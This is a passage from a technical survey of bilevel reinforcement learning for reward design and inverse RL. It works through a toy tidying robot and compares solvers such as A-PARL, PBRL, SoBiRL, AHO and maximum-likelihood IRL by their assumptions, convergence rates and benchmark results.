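In the tidying example, the feature for w is visible tidiness, and the feature for c is −1 for hiding and 0 otherwise. At w = 1, c = 0 and temperature 1, the gradient of the expected true value is −0.095 for w and +0.419 for c. Rewarding tidiness more would therefore slightly lower the expected true value, and penalising hidden dirt would raise it considerably. The covariance for c reduces to the probability of hiding times one plus the mean true value, or 0.457 × (1 − 0.083).

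At temperature 0.1 the gradient for c is 2.10, because the covariance has halved from 0.419 to 0.210 but is now divided by 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 shrinks the gradient at c = 0 to about 0.0000004, because the robot hides the dirt almost every time and the covariance nearly vanishes. At c = 0.2 the gradient is 50. The soft response is now nearly the same step function as the exact optimum, so a designer who starts at c = 0 would have almost no slope to follow.

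For tasks with many steps, Yang and colleagues derive a formula with the same factor of 1/τ, but with long-run quantities in place of the feature. An action gains probability if it leads to a larger discounted total of the feature than the policy's average from that state. In a large problem, the solver also has to compute these totals.

### A learner that takes K gradient steps

Both models so far describe where training ends. A designer can instead model the training itself, as a known number of updates from a known starting policy. Zheng, Oh and Singh, in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, use the smallest number, K = 1. If θ holds the policy's parameters, the response is

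θ′ = θ + α∇J(θ; w),

where α is the step size and J is the return under the task reward plus a learned bonus with parameters w. The upper level asks how much task reward the updated policy θ′ collects. It then adjusts w, and the cycle repeats from θ′.

This response doesn't require an optimum, so ties are not a problem. It also fits the purpose of a learned bonus, which is to help limited learners.

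The learned bonus improved on a standard learner in all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% in nine of them. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 settings of its extra parameters on each game and plotted the best results. On five simulated robots with delayed rewards, where they did not tune the settings for each robot, the bonus improved performance on four and reduced it on one.

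The main weakness of a one-step model is that it ignores later effects, so a bonus that improves the policy only after a hundred updates gets no credit for the improvement. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* follows the policy through several updates and judges each updated policy on the next batch of experience. This takes more memory and computation, because the designer has to differentiate through every update. Even with K = 1, judging θ′ properly would take fresh experience, and Zheng and colleagues avoid collecting it by reweighting the episode that they used for the update.

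The number of steps works much like a temperature. Suppose the tidying robot learns by *natural* policy gradient, which scales each step by its effect on the action probabilities. For a single choice with exact gradients, a step of size η multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηr(a)) and rescales. After K steps from a starting policy π₀,

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(Kηr(a)).

This is the soft response with reference policy π₀ and temperature 1/(Kη). With η = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, ten steps give the policy for temperature 1, and a hundred steps give the policy for temperature 0.1. When actions earn equal reward, the starting policy determines how often the learner chooses each one. At c = 0.2, where hiding the dirt and cleaning it are tied, a robot that starts out hiding three times as often as it cleans keeps that ratio however long it trains. The match is no longer exact with sampling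 noise or neural networks, but longer training still generally optimises the reward more strongly.

### The policy that training returns

Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, define the response as the policy that a fixed, randomised training algorithm actually returns. Let Z be the complete record of one training run, including every random draw, and let θ(Z) be the policy parameters it returns. The reward parameters w affect how likely each record is, and the upper level optimises the average over runs:

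F(w) = E[G(w, θ(Z))], with Z drawn from training on w,

where G is the designer's score for a reward together with the returned policy. This average exists whether the reward has one optimal policy or many. The designer can estimate its gradient from the probabilities of the training records, without differentiating through the updates.

Their learner must also obey a constraint, such as a limit on risk or on resources. Suppose the tidying robot has no penalty for hidden dirt but may hide it at most 20% of the time. With w = 1, the best it can do is clean 80% of the time and hide the dirt the other 20%, for a true value of 0.6. A penalty of 0.2 would make the robot indifferent between cleaning and hiding, but only the constraint fixes how often it does each. If training overshoots and the robot hides the dirt 25% of the time, the true value is 0.5.

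Saxena and Aggarwal prove bounds, averaged over training runs, on how far the returned policy falls short of the best permitted reward and how far it breaks the constraint. If one run in ten produced a robot that always hid the dirt and the other nine produced robots that never did, the robots would hide the dirt 10% of the time on average, well within the limit. A designer deploying a single robot would want a stronger guarantee.

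The theory relies on several assumptions, including a simulator that can restart from states it has already visited, and a policy that satisfies the constraint by some margin for every reward the designer might try. Part of the error comes from the limits of the policy class, and longer training does not remove it. The method may also need many interactions with the environment. The bound on the number needed to reduce both the learner's and the designer's errors to ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁸, so halving the errors multiplies it by about 256. Saxena and Aggarwal say that this bound is not a proven minimum, and better methods may need fewer interactions.

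### Misjudging the learner's strength

Each of these models can be wrong about how hard the learner will optimise. The table gives the tidying robot's mean true value at w = 1 for different penalties and strengths.

| Penalty c | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.083 | −0.762 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −0.041 | −0.462 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.462 | 1 |

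The stronger learner more strongly favours the actions with higher reward. At c = 0 it does worse than the weaker learner, as in the original example, because hiding has a higher reward than cleaning. It does better at c = 0.3 because cleaning then has the highest reward.

The covariance formula covers this case too. Write β = 1/τ for the learner's strength. The same differentiation, with β in place of a weight, gives

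∂E[V]/∂β = Cov(V, r).

Extra strength helps if reward and true value have positive covariance across the actions the learner currently takes. At temperature 1, this covariance is −0.095 for c = 0 and +0.046 for c = 0.3.

A trial with a weak learner can therefore hide a serious mistake. At temperature 1, the rewards with c = 0 and c = 0.3 differ by only 0.12 in mean true value, which a designer could easily attribute to noise. At temperature 0.1 they differ by 1.22. The covariance can also change sign as the learner gets stronger. Suppose hiding the dirt were only a minor fault, with a true value of −0.2 instead of −1, and c = 0. A robot that chose at random would score 0.267 on average, and training at temperature 1 would raise this to 0.283. At temperature 0.1 the score would be −0.057. The weak learner improves because it mostly gives up idling, but the strong one also replaces cleaning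 with hiding.

A learner that is weaker than expected tends to do less damage if the reward ranks the actions correctly. Wu and colleagues consider a designer who plans for an exact optimum but faces a soft response at temperature τ. If the designer's payoff is never negative and the reward has a margin, the designer still gets at least this fraction of the planned payoff:

1 − 2τ log|A| / (b(1 − γ)),

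where |A| is the number of actions and b is the learner's loss from choosing its second-best deterministic policy. For the tidying robot at c = 0.3, b is 0.1. If the designer's payoff is 1 for cleaning and 0 otherwise, the bound guarantees 78% of it at temperature 0.01, although the robot in fact cleans more than 99.9% of the time. At temperature 0.1 the bound is negative and guarantees nothing, although the robot still cleans 73% of the time.

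If c is above 0.2, the designer can be sure that the robot's mean true value is positive without knowing its temperature. This is guaranteed only for the three listed actions, and a new action at deployment could change the ranking.

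## Computing how a change of reward changes behaviour

Let θ be the policy's parameters and θ*(w) the parameters that the learner reaches under reward parameters w. By the chain rule, the hypergradient is

dF/dw = ∂F/∂w + (dθ*/dw)ᵀ ∂F/∂θ.

The difficult part is computing dθ*/dw, the *Jacobian*, which measures how much each policy parameter changes when each reward parameter changes. Some solvers compute it directly, some use a shortcut that works only for soft responses, and others do without it.

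The tidying robot example can be used to check a solver. With w = 1 and temperature 1, the covariance formula gave a slope of 0.419 for mean true value as c, the amount deducted for hidden dirt, rises from zero. A correct solver should give the same slope.

### Implicit differentiation

At an optimum, the gradient of the learner's objective is zero:

∇_θ J(θ*(w), w) = 0.

This holds for every w, so the derivative of the left side with respect to w is also zero. Write H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to θ, and M for the mixed derivatives with respect to θ and w. Then

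H (dθ*/dw) + M = 0, so dθ*/dw = −H⁻¹M.

For the tidying robot, let the policy have one adjustable score for cleaning and one for hiding, with the score for idling fixed at 0, and let each action's probability be proportional to exp(score). At c = 0, with a semicolon between the rows of the matrix,

H = (−0.234, 0.171; 0.171, −0.248) and M = (0.171, −0.248).

The solution is (0, −1), so a small increase in c lowers the hiding score by the same amount and does not change the cleaning score. The derivative of mean true value with respect to the hiding score is −0.419, so the hypergradient is +0.419, as expected.

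A-PARL, the algorithm that Chakraborty and colleagues propose for their framework, repeats this calculation in a loop:

1. Take K policy-gradient steps on the current reward.
2. Treat the resulting policy as optimal, and use its trajectories to estimate H and M.
3. Put −H⁻¹M into the data term of the gradient, add the fit term, and update the reward.

The average squared length of the hypergradient over T reward updates provably shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The proof assumes exact values for every derivative, which optimisation papers call oracle access. It also assumes that the learner's optimum is unique, that no eigenvalue of H is close to zero, and that J satisfies the *Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition*. The PL condition requires the squared length of J's gradient to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the gap between J and its maximum, so J has no plateaus below its maximum.

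The assumption that H is invertible is demanding. The tidying robot satisfies it only because the idling score is fixed. With three free scores, adding the same constant to all of them changes no probability, so H has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. Large neural networks often have many directions in parameter space that leave the policy unchanged in this way. The lower level in PARL also has no entropy term, so a policy of this exponential form can reach its optimum only as the scores go to infinity, where H shrinks to zero.

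Even an invertible H can be hard to estimate. At temperature 1 the smaller of its two curvatures is 0.070, but at temperature 0.1 it is 0.000002, because the robot almost never idles and the data barely constrain the idling probability. A sampling error larger than the curvature can reverse its sign, which makes the Jacobian meaningless in that direction. Adding a small constant to H's diagonal stabilises the calculation but biases the result.

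The formula that Chakraborty and colleagues print for H also appears to omit a term. In a one-step problem, differentiating expected reward twice gives

H = Σ π(a) r(a) [∇² log π(a) + ∇log π(a) ∇log π(a)ᵀ],

and their version has only the first part of the bracket. Adding a constant to every reward should leave H unchanged, because it doesn't affect which policy is best. It does leave the full formula unchanged, but not the shorter one.

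In experiments on simulated robots, A-PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than competing methods. The size of the Hessian H remains an obstacle for larger models, since a policy with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Some language-model methods therefore approximate the inverse of H with influence functions, which estimate how a change in training data would alter a model.

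### Differentiating through the learning steps

Unrolling does not assume that the learner has reached an optimum. If each learning step is θ_{k+1} = θ_k + α∇_θJ(θ_k, w), then the Jacobian D_k = dθ_k/dw follows its own recurrence:

D_{k+1} = D_k + α(H_k D_k + M_k), with D₀ = 0.

The designer runs the learner for K steps and updates the derivative D at each step. If learning converges, D stops changing when HD + M = 0, the equation that implicit differentiation solves. Shen and colleagues therefore describe this family of methods as an iterative relaxation of the implicit approach.

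If the tidying robot starts from equal probabilities and takes ten natural-gradient steps of size 0.1, with the entropy term included, raising c by one unit lowers the hiding score by 0.651 instead of 1, and the hypergradient is 0.258 instead of 0.419. The value 0.258 is correct if the robot will stop after ten steps, but too small if it will train to convergence.

Unrolling uses second derivatives at every step but never inverts a matrix. The usual method computes the derivative backwards from the last step, so it has to store or recompute every intermediate policy. The derivative also has to include the effect of changes in early policies on the data for later steps, which code omits if it treats the sampled trajectories as fixed.

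### Using the form of the soft response

The inverse Hessian turns out to be unnecessary for the tidying robot. Its H is −τ times a matrix A of variances and covariances between the robot's choices, and M is the same A times the derivative of the rewards. A cancels, leaving

dθ*/dw = (1/τ) ∂r/∂w.

Yang and colleagues extend this to tasks with many steps. For a soft response,

∇log π(a|s) = (∇Q(s, a) − ∇V(s))/τ,

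where the gradients are with respect to w. ∇Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total of ∇r when the learner takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, and ∇V(s) is the corresponding total from state s. A designer can estimate both by running the policy and adding up reward gradients in the way one would normally add up rewards. Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning has a still simpler gradient that also needs no Hessian.

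In each round, the SoBiRL algorithm starts from the previous round's policy and trains it close to its optimum. It then estimates ∇Q and ∇V, uses them to form the hypergradient, and updates the reward. The theory covers finite sets of states and actions and assumes that the policy can represent any soft response.

For neural networks, Saxena and colleagues propose Approximate Hypergradient Optimization (AHO), which replaces ∇Q and ∇V with substitutes that follow the same kind of recurrence as ordinary values, and learns them with an algorithm similar to Q-learning. Each substitute has one component for every reward parameter, which could require a lot of computation if the reward is itself a large network.

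### Charging for the learner's shortfall

Shen and colleagues avoid the Jacobian by choosing the reward and a candidate policy together. They subtract a charge for any amount by which the candidate falls short of the learner's optimum:

maximise F(w, π) − λp(w, π), where p(w, π) = max J(w, π′) − J(w, π).

The maximum runs over all policies π′, and λ sets the size of the charge. They call p the *value penalty*. If π* is the learner's best policy, the derivative of p is

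∇_w p = E[Σ γᵗ∇r under π*] − E[Σ γᵗ∇r under π].

π* also changes with w, but that has no first-order effect on the maximum because π* is already at the top. The solver therefore needs no derivative of the response.

This gives a useful slope even for a robot that always takes the best action, whose true value is flat in c almost everywhere. At c = 0, the robot hides the dirt. Suppose the candidate policy cleans it. Raising c by 0.01 lowers the best achievable reward by 0.01 but leaves the candidate's reward unchanged, so the shortfall shrinks. The solver keeps raising c until c reaches 0.2, where cleaning and hiding earn the robot the same reward. It stops there because the candidate still cleans, which amounts to the optimistic convention for ties.

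If the penalty weight λ is too small, the solver returns a wrong answer. Suppose that c cannot exceed 0.1. The robot will then always hide the dirt, because hiding earns 0.9 and cleaning earns 0.8. But with λ = 5, a candidate that cleans scores 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and one that hides scores −1. The solver therefore returns the cleaning candidate and a mean true value of 1, but a robot trained on the returned reward would get a true value of −1. The hiding candidate scores higher only when λ exceeds 20.

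Shen and colleagues prove a general bound that matches this threshold. If λ is at least C/δ, where C is twice the largest absolute value of F, the shortfall at the penalised optimum is at most δ. Here C = 2, so λ = 20 is enough for δ = 0.1.

They also propose a *Bellman penalty*, which compares the candidate with the best policy one decision at a time, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. With an entropy term, it equals τ times the KL divergence between the candidate and the soft response, averaged over a fixed distribution of states. For this penalty, λ must be at least L/√(τδ), where L limits how quickly F can change with the policy. Dividing δ by 100 therefore multiplies the required λ by 10, compared with 100 for the value penalty. The two values of δ measure different shortfalls, though, so this does not show that the Bellman penalty always takes less computation.

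Their algorithm, PBRL, works as follows:

1. Train a separate policy close to the optimum for the current reward.
2. Use it to compute the gradient of either penalty.
3. Move the reward parameters and the candidate policy one step along the gradient of the penalised objective.

The permitted step size shrinks as λ grows, so a very large λ slows progress. When the lower level is a two-player zero-sum game, Shen and colleagues use a different penalty, which sums how much each player could gain by changing only its own policy.

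Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar penalty to estimate the hypergradient itself. In each round they train one policy to maximise J and another to maximise J + σF, where σ is small and corresponds to 1/λ. Comparing the two shows how the learner would move if it cared slightly about the designer's objective. For the tidying robot, the estimated slope in c is

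(probability of hiding under J − probability of hiding under J + σF)/σ.

With σ = 1 this gives 0.333, and with σ = 0.1 it gives 0.418, close to the correct 0.419. But dividing by a small σ magnifies noise. If each probability has an independent sampling error of 0.01, the error in the slope is about 0.14 at σ = 0.1 and 1.4 at σ = 0.01. Reducing σ further would therefore require much more data.

### Updating both levels at once

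Training the learner almost to convergence before each reward update takes a lot of compute. A *two-timescale* method updates both levels in every round but changes the reward much more slowly, so the policy stays near its target as the target moves. With natural-gradient steps of size η, the tidying robot's hiding score lags behind its target by about v/(ητ²), where v is the change in c per round and τ is the temperature. If v = 0.004, η = 0.1 and τ = 1, the lag is 0.04. If τ is 0.1 instead, the lag would settle at 4 if c kept rising steadily. A stronger learner therefore needs slower reward updates or faster policy updates.

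Yang and colleagues' M-SoBiRL uses this idea when the transition probabilities are known. In each round, it makes a fixed number of updates to the learner's values, starting from the previous round's values, and takes one gradient step towards solving the linear equations in the hypergradient instead of solving them from scratch. Yang and colleagues prove that the number of value updates per round can stay the same whatever accuracy the designer wants.

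### Searching without derivatives

Black-box search treats training as a procedure that takes a reward and returns a score. The designer proposes some rewards, trains a learner on each, measures F, and uses the scores to choose the next proposals. Singh and colleagues' comparison of 54,000 reward functions was an exhaustive search of this kind.

This works with any learner, even one whose code the designer cannot inspect. It can also handle jumps in behaviour. For a tidying robot that always takes the best action, halving the interval from 0 to 1 ten times would locate the threshold at c = 0.2 to within 0.001.

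A finite-difference estimate needs two training runs per reward parameter, and randomness between runs can obscure the slope. Suppose mean true value varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the designer compares runs at 0.05 above and below the current c. The estimated slope then has a standard deviation of 0.71, larger than the true slope of 0.419. Averaging 50 pairs of runs would reduce this standard deviation to 0.1. Black-box search is therefore most practical when the reward has few parameters and the learner trains quickly.

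### What the published rates count

In the table, a round is one update of the reward, ε is the target accuracy, and a dash means none of the papers discussed here gives a rate. The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors. None of the methods needs differentiable environment dynamics, because a policy gradient uses the derivatives of action probabilities.

| Solver | Second derivatives | Near-optimal policy each round | What must be differentiable | Stated rate | Main assumptions |
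|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PARL | Yes, with an inverse | Yes | Policy and reward | 1/ε rounds | Exact derivatives, unique optimum, invertible Hessian |
| Unrolling | Yes | No | Learning rule | – | Known learning steps |
| PBRL | No | Yes | Policy and reward | λ/ε rounds | Finite states and actions, unique response |
| Gaur and colleagues | No | Two policies | Policy and reward | 1/ε rounds, 1/ε³ samples | PL condition on J + σF |
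| SoBiRL | No | Yes | Reward | 1/ε rounds | Finite states and actions, exact averages |
| SoBiRL with sampling | No | Yes | Reward | 1/ε^1.5 rounds, 1/ε^3.5 samples | Finite states and actions |
| M-SoBiRL | No | No | Reward and F | 1/ε rounds | Known, finite environment |
| AHO | No | Yes | Policy and reward | 1/ε rounds, 1/ε² samples | PL condition on J, locally invertible Hessian |
| Two-timescale method of Hong and colleagues (2023) | Yes | No | Policy and F | 1/ε^2.5 rounds | Finite states and actions |
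| Black-box search | No | One per trial | Nothing | – | Repeatable training runs |

The entry for Hong and colleagues comes from a comparison by Saxena and colleagues.

In most of these rates, ε limits the average squared length of the hypergradient, but the theorem for PBRL concerns the gradient of the penalised objective, taken over the reward and the candidate policy together. Unless λ is large, that gradient can be small while the candidate is still some way from what a learner would do. If the designer ties the permitted shortfall to ε, PBRL's rate becomes 1/ε² with the value penalty and 1/ε^1.5 with the Bellman penalty. Yang and colleagues keep λ in their comparison of the methods, but Gaur and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues list PBRL's rate as 1/ε.

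A-PARL's 1/ε rate is the number of rounds needed when the derivatives are exact. It excludes the data needed to estimate them, so it cannot be compared with AHO's 1/ε², which is a number of samples.

The two most recent sample bounds are easier to compare. For continuous states and actions, Gaur and colleagues have to choose σ² of order ε to control the bias of the penalty. The noise is divided by σ², so they need about 1/ε² samples in each of 1/ε rounds. In July 2026, Saxena and colleagues removed this trade-off between bias and noise by using the form of the soft response, and they need only about 1/ε samples per round. Because ε refers to a squared length, halving the length of the hypergradient means dividing ε by four, which takes about 64 times as many samples under the older bound and 16 times as many under the newer one.

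This is a substantial theoretical improvement, but some errors remain however much data the designer collects if the networks cannot represent the learner's values or its soft response accurately. AHO never calculates a Hessian, but its proof still assumes that the Hessian is invertible at the optimum the learner approaches. The PL condition is also questionable for reinforcement learning. According to Yang and colleagues, researchers have proved only a weaker version, in which the fixed multiple may vary with the policy. For example, a robot that almost always hides the dirt learns very slowly that cleaning is better, because it hardly ever tries cleaning.

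### Tests of the penalty method

Shen and colleagues tested PBRL on learning from preferences in the Atari games Seaquest, BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man. They followed the set-up of Christiano and colleagues, but with a simulated rater that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. They compared PBRL with Christiano and colleagues' alternating method and with a standard learner trained on the true score. On Seaquest, PBRL's final score was similar to the alternating method's, but PBRL was more stable. On the other two games, PBRL scored higher than the alternating method, and its best episodes were comparable with those of the learner trained on the true score.

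Shen and colleagues plotted these results without tabulating them. Yang and colleagues later ran their own comparison with 3,000 labelled pairs and five random seeds, and gave average true returns:

| Task | Alternating method | PBRL | SoBiRL | Learner given the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,125 | 6,798 | 8,460 | 9,780 |
| Seaquest | 562 | 651 | 747 | 891 |
| Space Invaders | 484 | 554 | 596 | 784 |
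| HalfCheetah | 3,467 | 4,023 | 4,284 | 5,770 |
| Walker2d | 2,389 | 2,258 | 2,996 | 4,553 |
| Hopper | 2,456 | 2,799 | 2,812 | 2,208 |

The last three tasks involve simulated moving bodies. PBRL beat the alternating method on five of the six tasks, which supports Shen and colleagues' claim. SoBiRL beat both methods on all six, but Yang and colleagues designed it, and its results on BeamRider varied widely (±1,989).

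Shen and colleagues tested incentive design in a two-player zero-sum game with ten states, five actions per player, and randomly generated transitions and rewards. The designer could add between 0 and 0.2 to the players' reward for each combination of state and actions, and aimed to maximise its own separate reward. Across five random environments, PBRL and an existing meta-gradient method both brought the players close to equilibrium. Both also gave the designer a higher reward than a constant incentive did, and PBRL gave the highest. The designer's objective did not include the cost of the incentives, so the result is only weak evidence of how the methods would perform when incentives are expensive.

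A third test used games with 100 states in which a leader and a follower had five actions each. Over ten random games, the leader earned more with PBRL than with a method in which each player followed its own gradient, and the value penalty did better than the Bellman penalty. The follower's shortfall fell to zero, so the leader's gain did not depend on the follower keeping a policy it would have abandoned.

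### Choosing a solver and spotting failure

The best method usually depends on the learner. If the learner has an entropy or KL term and a flexible policy, the methods of Yang and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues are the natural place to start, because they need no Hessian and no penalty weight. Unrolling suits a learner that will take only a few known steps. A penalty method is more attractive when the learner's response can jump or the Hessian is unreliable. Implicit differentiation is more attractive when the policy is small enough to compute the Hessian accurately. If the reward has only a few parameters, black-box search may be simpler than any of these.

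An under-trained lower level can give a hypergradient with the wrong sign. Suppose again that hiding the dirt is a minor fault with a true value of −0.2, and the robot has temperature 0.1. After five natural-gradient steps of size 0.1, the unrolled slope in w is +0.008, so the designer would raise the reward for visible tidiness. At convergence the slope is −0.252. The early policy still idles often, so a larger w mostly replaces idling with useful cleaning, but later in training a larger w mostly replaces cleaning with hiding. A designer can check for this problem by increasing K and seeing whether the hypergradient changes direction.

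Noise in the Hessian makes hypergradients differ widely between separate batches of data, or makes results depend heavily on the constant added to the diagonal. If λ is too low in a penalty method, the candidate policy scores well but a learner trained on the returned reward behaves differently. Raising λ, and reducing the step size with it, corrects this. A useful check for any solver is to train a fresh learner on the final reward and compare its score with the one the solver returned.

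### Why a stationary point may still be a bad reward

These theorems all guarantee a small gradient, meaning that small changes to the reward would barely change the objective. For a robot at temperature 0.01, true value has almost no slope at c = 0, so a solver that stops when the gradient is small would stop there immediately, with a mean true value of almost −1. Raising c to 0.3 would bring the value close to 1, but this can't be inferred from the slope at c = 0. Starting the search from several rewards, or solving first at a high temperature and then lowering it, may help find the better region.

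The objective can also be wrong, and a faster solver would not fix that. When the upper level scores on-policy comparisons of photographs, the tidying robot's hypergradient is exactly zero at w = 0.76, where the mean true value is −0.061.

The stated objective and the true return can diverge widely, as they did in Yang and colleagues' BeamRider results. The alternating method's reward model predicted about 85% of preferences correctly and SoBiRL's about 54%, yet SoBiRL earned the higher true return. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the part of the hypergradient that explores rewards leading to better policies. That explanation is incomplete, because the upper level is supposed to maximise the likelihood of the preferences, and 54% is barely better than guessing. SoBiRL's comparisons may have been harder to predict, but its high return is not good evidence that it optimised its own objective.

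## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning combines the demonstration objective with a learner that gives a soft response, and the resulting bilevel problem has an unusually simple hypergradient. With later actions discounted, the problem is

maximise F(w) = E[Σ γᵗ log π_w(aₜ | sₜ)] over w,

where the average runs over the expert's trajectories and π_w is the soft response to the reward r(s, a; w). Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, stated the problem in this form and proposed an algorithm that never has to train the learner to convergence between reward updates.

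### The likelihood and its gradient

For a soft response at temperature τ,

log π_w(a | s) = (r(s, a; w) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s))/τ,

where V is the learner's soft value. When these terms are added up along an expert trajectory, the values cancel. V at each later state appears once with a plus sign, from the step that led there, and once with a minus sign, from the step that starts there. Only the value of the first state remains:

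F(w) = (expert's expected return under r − E[V(s₀)])/τ.

V(s₀) is the highest total of reward and entropy that any policy can achieve. The likelihood is therefore high when the expert does nearly as well as the best possible learner under the fitted reward. The expert's entropy does not depend on w, so maximising the likelihood is equivalent to minimising Shen and colleagues' value penalty with the expert's policy as the candidate.

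V(s₀) is a maximum over policies so, as with the value penalty, the movement of the best policy has no first-order effect on it. Only the direct effect of w on the reward remains, which gives

∇F = (E[Σ γᵗ∇r] for the expert − E[Σ γᵗ∇r] for the learner)/τ.

The solver needs no Hessian because the policy affects F only through the learner's own optimal value, so the gradient of F has no term for how the policy changes with the reward. It would have one if F were the designer's true value or the return on some other task.

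The designer can estimate the gradient by running the learner, adding up the reward gradients along its trajectories, and subtracting the result from the same total for the expert. The update lowers the reward for anything the learner does more often than the expert. If the learner finds a loophole that the expert never uses, the update lowers the reward for using it, and nobody has to label the learner's trajectories.

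### Fitting the tidying robot's reward

Suppose an expert cleans the room 90% of the time, hides the dirt 5% of the time and idles 5% of the time. The robot's reward is w × visible tidiness − c × hidden dirt, and its temperature is 1. At w = 1 and c = 0, the robot hides the dirt with probability 0.457, compared with the expert's 0.05, and its mean visible tidiness is 0.757, compared with the expert's 0.77. These differences give a gradient of +0.013 for w and +0.407 for c, so the first update mostly raises the penalty for hidden dirt.

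The updates stop when the robot matches the expert on both features, which here means matching all three probabilities. The expert cleans 18 times as often as it idles, so 0.8w = log 18 = 2.89 and w = 3.61. It hides the dirt as often as it idles, so w − c = 0 and c = 3.61. The table compares this fit with one that has no sensor for hidden dirt.

| Reward family | Best fit | Clean | Hide | Idle | Mean true value |
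|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidiness only | w = 1.11 | 0.376 | 0.469 | 0.155 | −0.093 |
| Tidiness and hidden dirt | w = c = 3.61 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.850 |

Without the sensor, the robot matches the expert's average tidiness of 0.77 mainly by hiding dirt. The fit is as good as that family of rewards allows, and more demonstrations would not improve it.

Even the better reward differs from what the designer wants. It assigns 2.89 to cleaning and 0 to both hiding and idling, although the true value of hiding is −1 and that of idling is 0. The expert mistakenly hides and idles equally often, which under the model implies that the expert is indifferent between them. If the robot couldn't clean because its vacuum cleaner broke, it would hide the dirt half the time.

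### Feature matching and discriminators

Ziebart and colleagues reached a similar method from another direction in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They looked for a policy whose average features match the expert's, and among the policies that do, they chose the one with the highest entropy. Zeng and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this problem and the maximum-likelihood one are Lagrangian duals, with the reward weights as the multipliers on the matching constraints. At the solution the average log-likelihood equals minus the policy's entropy. For the tidying robot both have size 0.394. (The theorem as Zeng and colleagues print it lacks the minus sign.)

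The link is easiest to see by writing both problems with one function:

G(w, π) = return of π under r + τ × entropy of π − expert's return under r.

By the formula for F above, maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising over w the maximum of G over π. The reversed problem is to maximise over π the minimum of G over w. If a policy's average features differ from the expert's, w can be chosen to make G arbitrarily negative. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest entropy among those that match the expert's average features. With a linear reward the order makes no difference, so the two problems share a solution, called a *saddle point*. F is also concave in this case, so any reward where the gradient vanishes is a best fit.

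A bilevel problem can be rewritten as a min-max problem whenever the upper-level objective depends on the policy only through the lower level's optimal value and improves as that value falls. The likelihood meets this condition for any kind of reward, including a neural network. But with a neural network, the order of the min and the max may matter, so there may be no saddle point, and training can end at a reward that is only locally optimal. An upper-level objective such as true value does not meet the condition, so treating it as a min-max problem would solve a different problem.

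The early maximum-entropy algorithms solved for the policy again at each reward update, which is too slow for large problems. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) instead estimated the learner's half of the gradient from a policy still in training. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, or GAIL (Ho and Ermon, 2016), replaced the reward with a *discriminator*, a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's. The learner receives reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

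This can produce a good policy but a poor reward. Against a tidying robot that acts at random, the best discriminator has log-odds of 0.99 for cleaning and −1.90 for the other two actions. Once the robot matches the expert, all three log-odds are zero, and a new robot trained on that discriminator would act at random. Fu, Luo and Levine dealt with this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), or AIRL, by building the learner's own probability into the discriminator:

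D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

When the robot matches the expert, f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. Cleaning then scores 2.89 more than hiding or idling, as in the maximum-likelihood fit.

A later method, IQ-Learn, avoids the alternation by solving the min-max problem for the soft value Q(s, a) alone. The reward is then Q(s, a) minus the discounted value of the next state. According to Zeng and colleagues, the method is efficient for imitation, but the recovered reward is often inaccurate because the learned Q only approximately satisfies the equation that links it to a reward.

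### One policy step per reward step

Zeng and colleagues keep an explicit reward and make each round cheap. One round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the soft value Q of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Replace the policy with one that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q).
3. Draw one expert trajectory and one trajectory from the new policy.
4. Move w by a small step in the direction of the expert's discounted reward-gradient total minus the learner's.

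The policy in step 2 is not yet the soft response to the current reward, so the gradient in step 4 is biased. The reward has to change slowly to keep this bias small, as in other two-timescale methods. Under a fixed reward, each policy step multiplies the error in Q by at most γ, while each reward step adds an error proportional to its size. If the reward steps are proportional to 1/√K over K rounds, the average gap between the policy's log-probabilities and those of the soft response shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, and so does the average squared length of the gradient.

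In the notation of the solver comparison, this takes about 1/ε² rounds, compared with 1/ε for several solvers that train a near-optimal policy in every round. The theorem also assumes that step 1 is exact. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues replaced steps 1 and 2 with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

They tested the method on simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with a single expert trajectory per task. One version of their reward depends on the state and action, and the other only on the state. The table gives average true returns over six random seeds. Behaviour cloning copies the expert's actions by supervised learning, and f-IRL fits a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state.

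| Task | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | State-only | State-action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
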